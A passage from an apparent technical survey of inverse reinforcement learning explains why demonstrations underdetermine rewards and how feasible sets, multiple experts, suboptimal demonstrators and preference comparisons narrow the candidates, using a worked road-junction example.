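If two rewards predict the same behaviour, $P(\mathcal{D} \mid r)$ is the same for both, so the demonstrations never change their relative probability. For example, if the true reward and the reluctant driver's reward both always lead to the main road, a learner that initially assigns the true reward nine times the probability of the other will still do so after a million trips. This helps if the learner has good reason for its prior, because the prior can express knowledge that isn't in the recordings.

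### The average of the rewards that fit

For a learner without such knowledge, Lazzati and Metelli divide existing methods into three groups. Best-case methods choose any reward that fits the demonstrations, with no guarantee that it is the true one. Worst-case methods minimise the largest regret over the rewards that fit, which can make them too cautious. Average-case methods, which Lazzati and Metelli favour, minimise the average regret over those rewards.

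A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average return over many reward functions equals its return under the average reward function. To maximize average return, the learner can therefore average the reward functions first and then plan once.

The result depends on how the learner weights the rewards. An obvious choice is to treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, as Ramachandran and Amir did in 2007. Lazzati and Metelli show that this choice favours some policies over others. Suppose the junction also has a detour that always reaches the destination. Under the uniform prior, the shortcut is the best road about 37% of the time, and the main road and the detour about 31.5% each. The main road and the detour lead to the same place, so they tend to be good or bad together, and each is best in only some of the cases where arriving is valuable.

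To remove this bias, Lazzati and Metelli bound the values and advantages that a reward produces instead of the reward itself. Each policy then has an equally large set of rewards that fit it. If $\mathcal{X}$ is the set for the observed policy, its centroid is

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{X})}\int_{\mathcal{X}} r \, dr$$

After rescaling, the centroid for an optimal expert is the imitation reward, which is 1 for the expert's action in each state the expert visits and 0 for every other action there. In the formula for the feasible set, each reward comes from a choice of state values $V$ and penalties $A$. The bounds on $V$ are symmetric around zero, so $V$ averages to zero. The penalties $A$ can't be negative and average to a positive value, so only the penalty remains in the centroid.

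For a maximum-entropy expert, the centroid is $\log \pi^E(a \mid s)$. At our junction, this is about −0.03 for the main road and −3.53 for the shortcut. Doubling both gives the reward we found earlier by setting the arbitrary value function to zero.

The centroid depends only on the expert's policy and the states the expert visits, so an offline learner doesn't have to estimate the dynamics. If the expert is optimal, the learner finds the exact centroid after seeing every state the expert visits, so the previous section's calculation for rare states applies. If the model of the expert is correct, a policy that is optimal under the centroid is also optimal under the true reward in the original environment.

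In a new environment, however, the centroid mostly rewards an agent for repeating the expert's actions. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of the direction controls in simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, the resulting agents tended to repeat the expert's choices in the states the expert had visited. The centroid is a reasonable answer for a learner that has no idea what the expert wants, but few learners know so little. If $V$ averaged 8 at the junction, 10 at the destination and 0 when stuck, and $A$ averaged 7, the same calculation would return the true reward.

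### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

All the rules above take the model of the demonstrator as given. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that has to infer the model too. They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the person's reward function and $p$ is a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

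For any policy $\pi$ and any reward, there is a compatible planner $p$, namely the one that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. So if the learner allows every planner, even complete knowledge of the policy rules out no reward. Under the models considered earlier, recordings from more environments could reduce the ambiguity. With every planner allowed, they can't be relied on to do so, because a suitable planner can account for whatever the person does in each environment.

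Several very different explanations fit the driver who always takes the main road.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and takes the main road | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the main road, 0 otherwise | Wants to be on the main road |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the main road, 0 otherwise | Hates the main road and always does what they hate |
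| Maximises total reward | True reward | Wants to arrive |
| Minimises total reward | Opposite of the true reward | Wants to get stuck and always fails |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the pairs in the first three rows degenerate. These pairs are compatible with any policy once we replace the main road with that policy's actions.

An agent that acts on the driver's behalf without any assumption about the planner can do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use a "no free lunch" theorem from Everitt and colleagues, who studied agents with corrupted reward signals. Under this theorem, for every policy there is some reward that makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. At the junction, if each reward lies between −1 and 1, one road can be better than the other by up to 3.6 points. The agent doesn't know which road is better, so the safest policy is to toss a coin, which can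 still lose 1.8 points per trip on average.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

Learners usually escape no-free-lunch theorems by preferring simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. This holds even though a driver who tries to get stuck and always fails sounds contrived. They measure the complexity $K$ of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it.

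Take any compatible pair $(p,R)$, including the true one, and a program that produces it. A few more instructions can apply $p$ to $R$, which gives the policy, and then construct a degenerate pair from that policy. Hence

$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \;\le\; K(p,R) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of the extra instructions. This holds for the simplest compatible pair too, so the degenerate pairs are always within $c$ of the minimum.

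A planner that ignores its input can reproduce a driver's choices at a million junctions without containing a list of them, which would be far longer than a short description of what the driver wants. Its program can instead contain the driver's real goals and real way of planning, use them to work out each choice, and still be paired with a reward of zero.

The same argument applies to $(-p,-R)$, where $-p$ treats every reward as its negative. Turning $(p,R)$ into this pair takes only a few instructions, so simplicity can't separate what someone wants from its exact opposite by more than a small constant.

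These results assume a programming language in which the extra instructions are short, which seems reasonable for any ordinary language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour a degenerate pair over the true one. They don't prove this, partly because they have no formal definition of a reasonable account of human preferences. Their evidence is that human irrationality takes a lot of information to describe. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper's planner would have to include such details. It would also have to specify which choices are rational, since people disagree about this and the observed behaviour doesn't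 settle it.

The conjecture is plausible, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it. A near-tie in simplicity between a reward and its opposite is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify what a person wants. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, points out that more data can't break the tie because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

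### Knowledge from outside the recordings

People can judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which rewards are likely.

Some of these assumptions can be very weak. If the learner assumes that people usually do better at getting what they want than they would by acting at random, it can reject the hypothesis that the driver wants to get stuck and always fails. This assumption doesn't come from the recordings, but almost nobody would dispute it. Psychology supplies more specific knowledge, such as the finding that people underestimate inertia when they predict how objects move. But calling a choice a mistake already requires some view of what the person wanted. The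 impossibility result therefore seems to rule out inference without assumptions, but it gives no reason to think that all assumptions are equally doubtful.

Researchers can also learn about demonstrators by watching them do a task whose reward is already known. Suppose drivers play a game that awards the same points as our example. If they take the shortcut on 29 trips in 1,000, the researchers can calculate that $\beta = 0.5$ and use this value for the same drivers on real roads. Researchers have used tasks with known rewards to estimate how reliably people choose the better option and what they believe about the dynamics. One group estimated people's driving expertise using the fact that drivers don't want to hit obstacles.

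This method works only if players care about the points and plan the same way in the game as on real roads. The estimate would be misleading for someone who finds crashes funny or takes more risks in a game. If both conditions hold, the method is a good reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, because the reward in the game is known and only the planner has to be inferred.

### When the model is wrong

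No model of human behaviour will ever be perfect, so it matters how accurate the model needs to be. Skalse and Abate derived necessary and sufficient conditions on how a demonstrator can depart from each standard model without leading the learner to faulty conclusions. As *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises their result, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality and has unlimited data finds the right optimal policies only if the demonstrator takes optimal actions most often.

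A Boltzmann-rational person takes the most valuable action most often, so the learner infers that the most frequent action is best. It makes the same inference even if the model is badly wrong in other ways. For the driver who tosses a coin on 6% of trips, the learner still identifies the better road, even if it greatly misjudges how much better that road is.

A false belief can do more harm. Suppose our driver wrongly thinks the shortcut gets through 95 times in 100. Under the true reward, the shortcut then seems worth 8.5 to the driver and the main road 8, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the driver takes the shortcut on about 56% of trips. Suppose the learner knows the cost of each road and assumes the driver knows the real probability of 0.2. It will infer that arriving is worth about 0.6 points instead of 10, and that the shortcut is the better road. More recordings would make the learner more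 confident in this conclusion.

The condition also covers only the original environment, so it gives no protection against the errors that appear once the roads change.

### Small errors in the model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied human models that are almost right. They measured a model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. They assumed that a correct model would identify a unique vector of reward parameters, $\theta^*$, and compared it with the estimate $\tilde\theta$ the learner gets from the wrong model.

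Their first theorem applies to any environment with continuous actions, such as steering angles, and to any dataset and any assumed model of the demonstrator. It shows that there is always a demonstrator whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, in every state and under every reward, but whose estimated reward has a squared error more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

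The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. Suppose the recordings contain a steering angle of 3.02 degrees. Adding a narrow spike in probability around that angle barely changes the overall distribution, so the KL divergence stays tiny. But the learner estimates the reward from the probability of exactly the recorded actions, so a spike that is present under one reward and absent under another can change which reward fits best.

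Hong and colleagues give a convincing reason to think this is unlikely in practice. The spikes would have to match a dataset that the demonstrator hasn't produced yet, and the demonstrator would have to strongly prefer 3.02 degrees to 3.03.

Their second theorem excludes such cases. It requires the log-probability of each action, under both the true and the assumed model, to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, with a curvature of at least $c$. Informally, if raising a reward makes someone less likely to choose an action, raising it further can't make them more likely to choose it. Under this condition,

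$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\big]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's real policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the model, and the average on the right runs over the states the demonstrator visits. A better model therefore guarantees a smaller limit on the error. Because the left side is squared, halving that limit requires a quarter of the divergence.

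The guarantee can still be weak. Suppose the learner knows the cost of each road and only has to infer the reward for arriving. It assumes $\beta = 0.5$, but the driver's real value is 0.6. The driver takes the shortcut on about 15 trips in 1,000, instead of the 29 that $\beta = 0.5$ would give, and the KL divergence is less than 0.005. The learner infers a reward of 11.75 for arriving, which is 1.75 too high. This error is within the bound because $c$ is also below 0.005, which makes $2/c$ more than 400. A reliable driver's choices barely change when the reward for arriving changes, so a small error in predicting the choices corresponds to a large error in the reward.

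Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that particular biases cause. If the demonstrator has false beliefs about the dynamics, the bound contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 when the discount factor is 0.99. For long tasks the guarantee may therefore be too loose to be useful.

Their experiments were more encouraging. In small grid worlds, they simulated demonstrators who underestimated how often they would slip or who cared too little about the future. The error in the inferred reward fell as the bias shrank. They then recorded ten people playing a version of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. Many players crashed before they moved far enough sideways, because they didn't properly account for gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate these players, then gave the learner models of human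 play that ranged from near-optimal play to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the learner located the pad.

This is good evidence that better models can help with real human mistakes. But the models improved by moving directly towards the right answer, which researchers wouldn't know in practice, and the learner had to infer only one number. Chan and colleagues (2021) tested many biases from the psychology literature and also found that wrong models can cause large errors and that better ones reduce them.

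### People who change their minds

Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, in which a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. Going home gives 0. With $k = 1$, the plan to buy and exercise looks worthwhile at the start:

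$$-1 - \tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = 1$$

After the purchase, exercise is one step closer, so the $-16$ counts in full. Exercise is now worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home looks better. Only exponential discounting always avoids such reversals.

What the person does depends on how they deal with the reversal. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees going home and never buys the membership. All three have the same reward function. A learner that assumed the person was optimal and discounted exponentially would misread the naive person, because buying a membership and going home is optimal only if the purchase costs nothing.

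Knowing how the person discounts doesn't single out the true reward. Skalse and Abate extend the Boltzmann-rational model to all three types and assume that the learner uses the correct one. In nearly every environment with a limited number of steps, each reward still has a counterpart that produces exactly the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the exponential discount factor equals the person's own discount for the first step, which is 1/2 in the gym example.

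This is a serious limit for an assistant meant to help people follow through on their plans. It would need to know what is best for the person without the reversals, and it can't learn that even from unlimited recordings of the person's behaviour. Skalse and Abate leave open how much worse the inference becomes if the learner also gets the discounting wrong.

### Learning the link from labelled examples

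If no hand-written model is accurate enough, a learner could try to learn the link between behaviour and reward. Shah and colleagues attempted this in 2019 and found it difficult without prior knowledge about the demonstrators. Schwarzer and colleagues skip the model of behaviour and train a neural network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, a method called supervised reward inference (SRI).

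The network is trained on many tasks, each with recordings of behaviour and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. One part of the network condenses the recordings into a summary of the task, and another uses this summary to predict the reward in a given state. Training reduces the squared error of these predictions. The network can then use unlabelled recordings from a new task to produce a reward function for an agent to train on.

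Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, SRI's prediction approaches the average of the true reward over everyone who might have produced the recordings. The proof requires a sufficiently flexible network, training tasks from the same distribution as the new ones, and labelled states that cover the whole state space.

Like Lazzati and Metelli's centroid, SRI's prediction is an average over the rewards that fit, but its weights come from data. Suppose three quarters of the labelled drivers who always take the main road have the true reward, and the rest have the imitation reward. SRI would then predict −1.5 for the main road, −1 for the shortcut, 7.5 for arriving and 0 for being stuck. Once the city clears the shortcut, the shortcut totals 6.5 under this reward and the main road totals 6, so the agent correctly switches. The recordings are the same as before, so the switch is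 due to the labels.

In tests with a simulated robot arm, SRI could infer a goal from behaviour that didn't achieve it. In one test, the arm only reached towards the place where an object should go, without moving the object. Agents trained on SRI's reward scored 0.82 on a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means the object is at the goal throughout. Agents trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and three standard imitation methods scored about 0. The comparison with the imitation methods favours SRI, since they had no labels and copying a gesture can't move an object.

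Schwarzer and colleagues measured how well SRI learned two tasks when the demonstrations were designed to circle the wrong place. The number of labels needed varied a lot.

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Total labels | Score for reaching a place | Score for moving an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 8,000 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 320,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 12.8 million | 0.93 | 0.78 |

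The researchers in these experiments already knew the reward labels because they had programmed the rewards, and a program also generated all the demonstrations. For real people pursuing their own goals, someone would have to label the rewards by hand or estimate them from other evidence, such as speech or facial expressions. The labels would then reflect the labeler's judgment of what the demonstrator wanted, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

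Coverage also remains a problem. When the labelled states left out regions that an agent might later explore, SRI sometimes inferred rewards that the agent could exploit without doing the task. At the junction, the labelled states would have to include being stuck, even though a driver who always takes the main road never gets stuck.

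## What further data would narrow the candidates?

At the junction, only two features of a reward affect which road is better. One is $A$, the number of points by which the main road beats the shortcut when $q = 0.2$. The other is $G$, the number of points by which arriving beats getting stuck. If the shortcut's chance of getting through changes to $q$, the main road's lead becomes

$$\text{lead}(q) = A - (q - 0.2)\,G$$

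Under the true reward, $A = 7$ and $G = 10$, so the main road leads by 7 now and trails by 1 once the city clears the shortcut. Under the imitation reward, $A = 1$ and $G = 0$, so the main road always leads. Choices made at $q = 0.2$ reveal the sign of $A$, or its size if the driver is Boltzmann-rational with a known $\beta$, but give no information about $G$. An agent that must handle changed roads needs data on both $A$ and $G$.

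### If the learner could redesign the roads

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), the learner runs experiments. In each one, it chooses the environment's dynamics and sees an optimal agent's complete policy there. The agent's reward depends only on the state and is the same in every experiment.

No experiment can reveal the reward's scale, detect an added constant or rule out a reward that is the same everywhere. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. They show that the right experiments can remove all other ambiguity about the reward.

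Their algorithm first finds the state with the highest reward by pairing up the states and letting the agent stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice shows which state it values more, and one experiment can test all the pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. The algorithm finds the worst state in the same way. In every other state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. By adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent, it finds each state's place on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 are enough.

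The same kind of search works at the junction. An optimal driver switches to the shortcut at $q = 0.9$, and seven experiments, each halving the range, locate this point to within 0.01. This implies that $A$ is about $0.7\,G$. The experiments can't determine whether $G$ is 10 or 1,000, but an optimal driver's choice depends only on the ratio of $A$ to $G$.

Amin and Singh concede that nobody has this much control over an environment. In a more realistic version, the learner greedily picks, from a limited list of environments, the one guaranteed to rule out the most rewards. They tested this on a 10-by-10 grid where the learner could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. With a single maze, even the best method they tried was wrong by more than 5 points on some square. After 25 greedily chosen mazes, the largest error averaged 0.27,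 compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random.

An offline learner can't choose mazes, but the result for random mazes suggests that variation nobody designed for the learner can remove much of the ambiguity. Recordings may contain such variation if they span roadworks, new speed limits or several towns.

### Noisy drivers in two towns

Since noisy experts reveal how much better one option is, two environments can be enough. Cao and colleagues consider two maximum-entropy experts who share a reward but face different dynamics or discount the future differently. Each expert's policy gives a formula for the reward that contains an unknown value function. Since the reward is the same, the two formulas must agree for every state and action:

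$$\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi_1(a \mid s) + v_1(s) - \gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')] = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi_2(a \mid s) + v_2(s) - \gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')]$$

With 100 states and 4 actions, this gives 400 equations for only 200 unknowns, which are the two experts' values in each state.

We can solve the equivalent problem at the junction by hand. Suppose the learner is given $\beta = 0.5$. In a town where $q = 0.2$, a driver takes the shortcut on 29 trips in 1,000, so the main road's lead is 7. In another town, the shortcut is always clear ($q = 1$), and a driver with the same reward takes it on 62% of trips, so the lead is −1. Raising $q$ from 0.2 to 1 lowers the lead by $0.8\,G$, so $7 - 0.8\,G = -1$ and $G = 10$. The learner can then use $G$ and the lead at $q = 0.2$ to predict how often the driver takes the shortcut at any $q$.

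Extra equations don't help if they repeat the others, as they would if the two towns were identical. Rolland, Viano and colleagues give a test for this that a computer can run in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With $n$ states, the equations identify the reward up to an added constant if and only if $2n - 1$ of them are independent. Two 100-state grids passed the test even though they differed only in the probability that a move went astray, which was 0.4 in one and 0.2 in the other.

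Experts in the same environment can also pass if they differ in patience. A driver who counts later rewards at half their value would see a lead of 3 instead of 7 at $q = 0.2$, and this difference again gives $G = 10$. But the learner must know how patient each driver is, which trip recordings don't include.

A deadline can replace the second expert, because someone with five minutes left behaves differently from someone with an hour left, even if their reward hasn't changed. Cao and colleagues prove that one noisy expert's behaviour up to a deadline can identify the reward up to a constant. Their proof assumes that the learner knows the reward for the final state and that different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different mixtures of states. Many recordings have a natural end, so this may be one of the more practical options for an offline learner. It doesn't help at our junction,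 where there is only one decision.

### When two environments are not enough

The equations can have a unique solution that is still very sensitive to error. Suppose the second town has $q = 0.25$ instead of 1. The lead there is 6.5, so the learner has to infer $G$ from a difference of only 0.5. If it misjudges one of the leads by 0.5, its estimate of $G$ is wrong by 10 points. With a second town at $q = 1$, the same mistake shifts the estimate by about 0.6.

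Errors in the estimated dynamics can also make dependent equations look independent. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test, which requires the equations to be independent by a larger margin than these errors could produce. The test needs a limit on the estimation error for every state-action pair, so an offline learner can use it only if the recordings cover every pair.

Some ambiguity remains however many experts the learner observes. No choice of road affects the weather, so a driver who enjoys sunshine behaves exactly like one who doesn't care about it, in every town. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward can't be identified if the state includes any variable that changes independently of the agent's actions. Customer demand and stock prices are other common examples, so most realistic problems probably include such a variable.

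This ambiguity often doesn't matter. A reward that fits two experts is certain to produce the right behaviour in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there wouldn't narrow the candidates further. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid with wind, where the agent's moves didn't affect the wind's direction. After they had observed four experts in different wind conditions, further experts didn't narrow the candidates. The inferred reward still wasn't the true one, but an agent trained on it behaved optimally in new wind conditions.

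They found the same in a model of a firm's investment decisions, in which productivity fluctuates on its own. Only 552 of the required 799 equations were independent, yet the learner could predict the firm's behaviour under much larger productivity shocks. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the learner recovered the weights exactly. That assumption is strong, but a firm's accounts make it more plausible than a similar assumption about a driver's tastes.

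With offline data, a more serious worry is that the experts may not have known that their environment had changed. Rolland and colleagues suggest using one expert in an environment that varies over time, provided that the expert adapts. Suppose our driver hasn't heard that the shortcut is clear and still takes it on only 29 trips in 1,000. The learner would calculate $7 - 0.8\,G = 7$ and wrongly conclude that $G = 0$, meaning that the driver doesn't care about arriving. Without evidence of what the driver believed, the extra data would make the inference worse.

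### Adding drivers known to be worse

Data from additional demonstrators in the same environment can also narrow the candidates. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) combine demonstrations from an optimal expert with those from worse-performing experts, which shrinks the feasible reward set.

Suppose the optimal driver always takes the main road, and a novice who always takes the shortcut is known to lose at most 7 points per trip. The optimal driver's choice implies that $A$ is at least 0, and the limit on the novice's loss implies that it is at most 7, so a reward that makes the shortcut 100 points worse no longer fits. The novice's recordings also serve as behaviour data.

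But $G$ is still completely free. The state values cancel out, so a driver's loss compared with the best policy is the sum of the penalties $A$ for the inferior actions they take, weighted by how often they take them. The learner therefore can't infer how much any driver wants to arrive from limits on the drivers' losses, however many drivers it watches at $q = 0.2$.

### Learning without an optimal driver

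Optimal experts are often the hardest demonstrators to find. Kim and colleagues instead use several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared suboptimality level $\varepsilon_k$, an upper limit on how far that demonstrator's performance falls below the optimum under the true reward.

They describe each demonstrator by an occupancy measure, $d_k(s,a)$, which is the share of time that the demonstrator spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. The demonstrator's return, suitably scaled, is then a weighted sum of rewards, $r \cdot d_k$. A reward fits demonstrator $k$ if

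$$\max_{d}\; r\cdot d \;-\; r\cdot d_k \;\le\; \varepsilon_k$$

where the maximum runs over every occupancy measure that some policy can produce. To avoid checking them all, Kim and colleagues introduce a value $v(s)$ for each state and require $v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$ for every action. The values then give an upper limit on the best possible return, and each demonstrator adds just one linear inequality:

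$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[v(s_0)] - r\cdot d_k \;\le\; \varepsilon_k$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state. The joint feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's inequalities. The method does not need a model of how a driver's mistakes arise.

For example, a driver takes the main road on nine trips in ten and loses at most 0.7 points per trip on average. If the main road is better by $A$ points, the driver loses $0.1\,A$ per trip on average, so $A$ is at most 7. If the shortcut is better, the driver loses nine tenths of its advantage, so that advantage is at most about 0.8 points. The learner can therefore rule out any reward that makes the shortcut much better, even though the driver isn't optimal.

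Adding another demonstrator never enlarges the joint set, and shrinks it if and only if the new demonstrator would lose more than their declared level under some reward still in the set. Suppose the new driver tosses a coin at the junction and has a declared level of 3.5 points. This driver loses no more than that under any remaining reward, so the set stays the same. A driver who takes the detour would add a limit on how bad the detour can be.

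Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition that is sufficient but not necessary. Let $\alpha$ be the share of time that the new demonstrator spends on state-action pairs nobody has demonstrated before, and $N$ the number of pairs already demonstrated. If rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, the set is certain to shrink when $\varepsilon' < \alpha / N$. This is because a reward spread evenly over the pairs already demonstrated makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, but the new demonstrator's unfamiliar behaviour rules it out. The condition is very demanding. If 20% of the new behaviour is unfamiliar and $N = 400$, the declared level $\varepsilon'$ has to be below 0.0005.

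### How close can imperfect demonstrators get?

The aim is to recover the feasible set that an optimal expert would have given. Kim and colleagues measure the remaining gap as the most that the truly optimal policy loses under any reward in the joint set.

If a mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour, the gap is guaranteed to be at most the total difference between the mixture's occupancy measure and the optimal one, plus the mixture's average declared level. If these are 0.1 and 0.05, the gap is at most 0.15.

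The other guarantee needs no demonstrator close to optimal. Take a wrong reward $\tilde r$, under which the optimal policy $d^*$ loses more than $\delta$. Suppose there is a correct reward $r'$, meaning one under which $d^*$ is optimal, and a demonstrator $k$ whose loss under $r'$ is within $\delta$ of the declared limit. Suppose also that moving from $r'$ to $\tilde r$ improves the optimal policy's return more than the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's loss under $\tilde r$ has three parts:

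$$\underbrace{\text{loss of } d^* \text{ under } \tilde r}_{>\,\delta} \;+\; \underbrace{(\tilde r - r')\cdot(d^* - d_k)}_{>\,0} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{loss of } d_k \text{ under } r'}_{\ge\,\varepsilon_k - \delta} \;>\; \varepsilon_k$$

This exceeds the declared limit, so the learner rejects $\tilde r$. If for every wrong reward there is at least one demonstrator who exposes it in this way, the gap is at most $\delta$. Demonstrators with different specialities can therefore rule out more wrong rewards together than any of them could alone.

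The joint set always includes a constant reward, so Kim and colleagues choose the reward in the set that maximises the difference in return between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy known to be much worse.

They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could shorten the route to a goal. Demonstrators ignored any portal they didn't know about. The comparison method was a maximum-entropy estimator that fits one reward to all the recordings together. Each score is the truly optimal policy's loss under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps, so lower is better.

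| Demonstrators | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Joint feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different single portal | Joint feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different single portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The rows with single portals are more impressive because no demonstrator there was near optimal. Maximum entropy barely improved because it favours what most demonstrators do, and most walked past any given portal. However, a constant reward would get a perfect 0 on this measure, so the scores are informative only because the selection rule ranks rewards higher when they separate the demonstrators from the baseline.

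In the other experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic questions. Each answer was a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" or "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The trained model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing.

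The wrong tools in the test were real, so the model couldn't succeed just by spotting the word "unknown". But human experts rarely divide their knowledge so neatly or mark their own gaps. Kim and colleagues also didn't train a new policy on the learned scores, so the experiment shows only that the scores rank answers better.

An offline learner can use this method, but the theorems treat the dynamics as known. The version for large problems checks the inequality for $v$ only at recorded states and actions, so it gives little information about the others. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for actions that no demonstrator took, which is another form of pessimism.

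### Who declares the levels?

This method depends on the declared levels. Suppose someone declares that the driver who takes the main road nine times in ten loses at most 0.5 points, when the driver actually loses 0.7. The learner then limits $A$ to at most 5 and discards the true reward. If the declared level is 2 instead, the true reward remains a candidate, but so do rewards under which the shortcut is better by up to 2.2 points. The coverage guarantee is especially sensitive to these levels because it needs them to be neither too low nor much too high.

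The recordings can't reveal that a declared level is too low. A constant reward makes every demonstrator optimal, so the joint set is never empty, whatever levels are declared. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may be unknown in practice and suggest starting with generous ones, then tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. That is sensible if the validation data contain independent evidence about the true reward, such as known good and bad answers, because otherwise there is no way to tell when the levels have become too tight.

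Both experiments used a declared level of 0.1 for every demonstrator, from the one who knew one portal to the one who knew all twenty. The good results suggest that the method can work with rough levels, but they don't show how it performs when the levels are wrong. For people, a level might come from a driving test or a task with known rewards, but it would have to be in the same units as the reward, and a test score isn't.

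### Comparing one trip with another

A person can also watch two recorded trips and say which went better. Such comparisons can reveal $G$ without any change to the roads. Developers use the same kind of comparison to train reward models for language models.

| Trip | Total under the true reward | In terms of $A$ and $G$, relative to the main road |
|---|---|---|
| Main road, arrives | 8 | 0 |
| Shortcut, arrives | 9 | $0.8\,G - A$ |
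| Shortcut, gets stuck | −1 | $-0.2\,G - A$ |

If the driver prefers the successful shortcut to the main road, $0.8\,G$ must be greater than $A$. This is also the condition for the shortcut to be better once the city clears it. This one comparison therefore rules out the imitation reward and the reluctant driver's reward, and an agent trained on any remaining reward will switch roads correctly after the change.

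For this, the learner needs only someone who can judge recordings, or even descriptions of trips that nobody took, and not access to the environment. But the person has to judge the trip as it turned out. Someone who thinks the driver took a foolish gamble and got lucky may prefer the main road, and the learner would then wrongly infer that $0.8\,G$ is less than $A$.

A single preference also gives only an inequality. To find the break-even point of 0.9, the learner needs a measure of how strong the preferences are. It can estimate this from how often people disagree or change their minds, if its model of the noise in their choices is correct. Otherwise, someone has to state how much better one option is than the other.

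Comparing drivers instead of individual trips reveals less. If the main-road driver outperforms the novice by at least 3 points on average, then $A$ is at least 3, but the comparison does not narrow $G$. Such comparisons still rule out the constant reward. Their margins also add up. If one driver beats a second by at least 3 points, and the second beats a third by at least 2, the best and worst policies must be at least 5 points apart.

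Demonstrations and comparisons fit into the same calculation because both give linear inequalities. In 2024, Kihyun Kim, Jiawei Zhang, Asuman Ozdaglar and Pablo Parrilo published *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback*, which Kim and colleagues build on. Linear programming finds the best solution to a problem whose goal and constraints are all linear. Demonstrations supply the inequalities described above, and a statement that demonstrator $i$ beats demonstrator $j$ by at least $\varepsilon_{ij}$ adds

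$$r\cdot(d_i - d_j) \;\ge\; \varepsilon_{ij}$$

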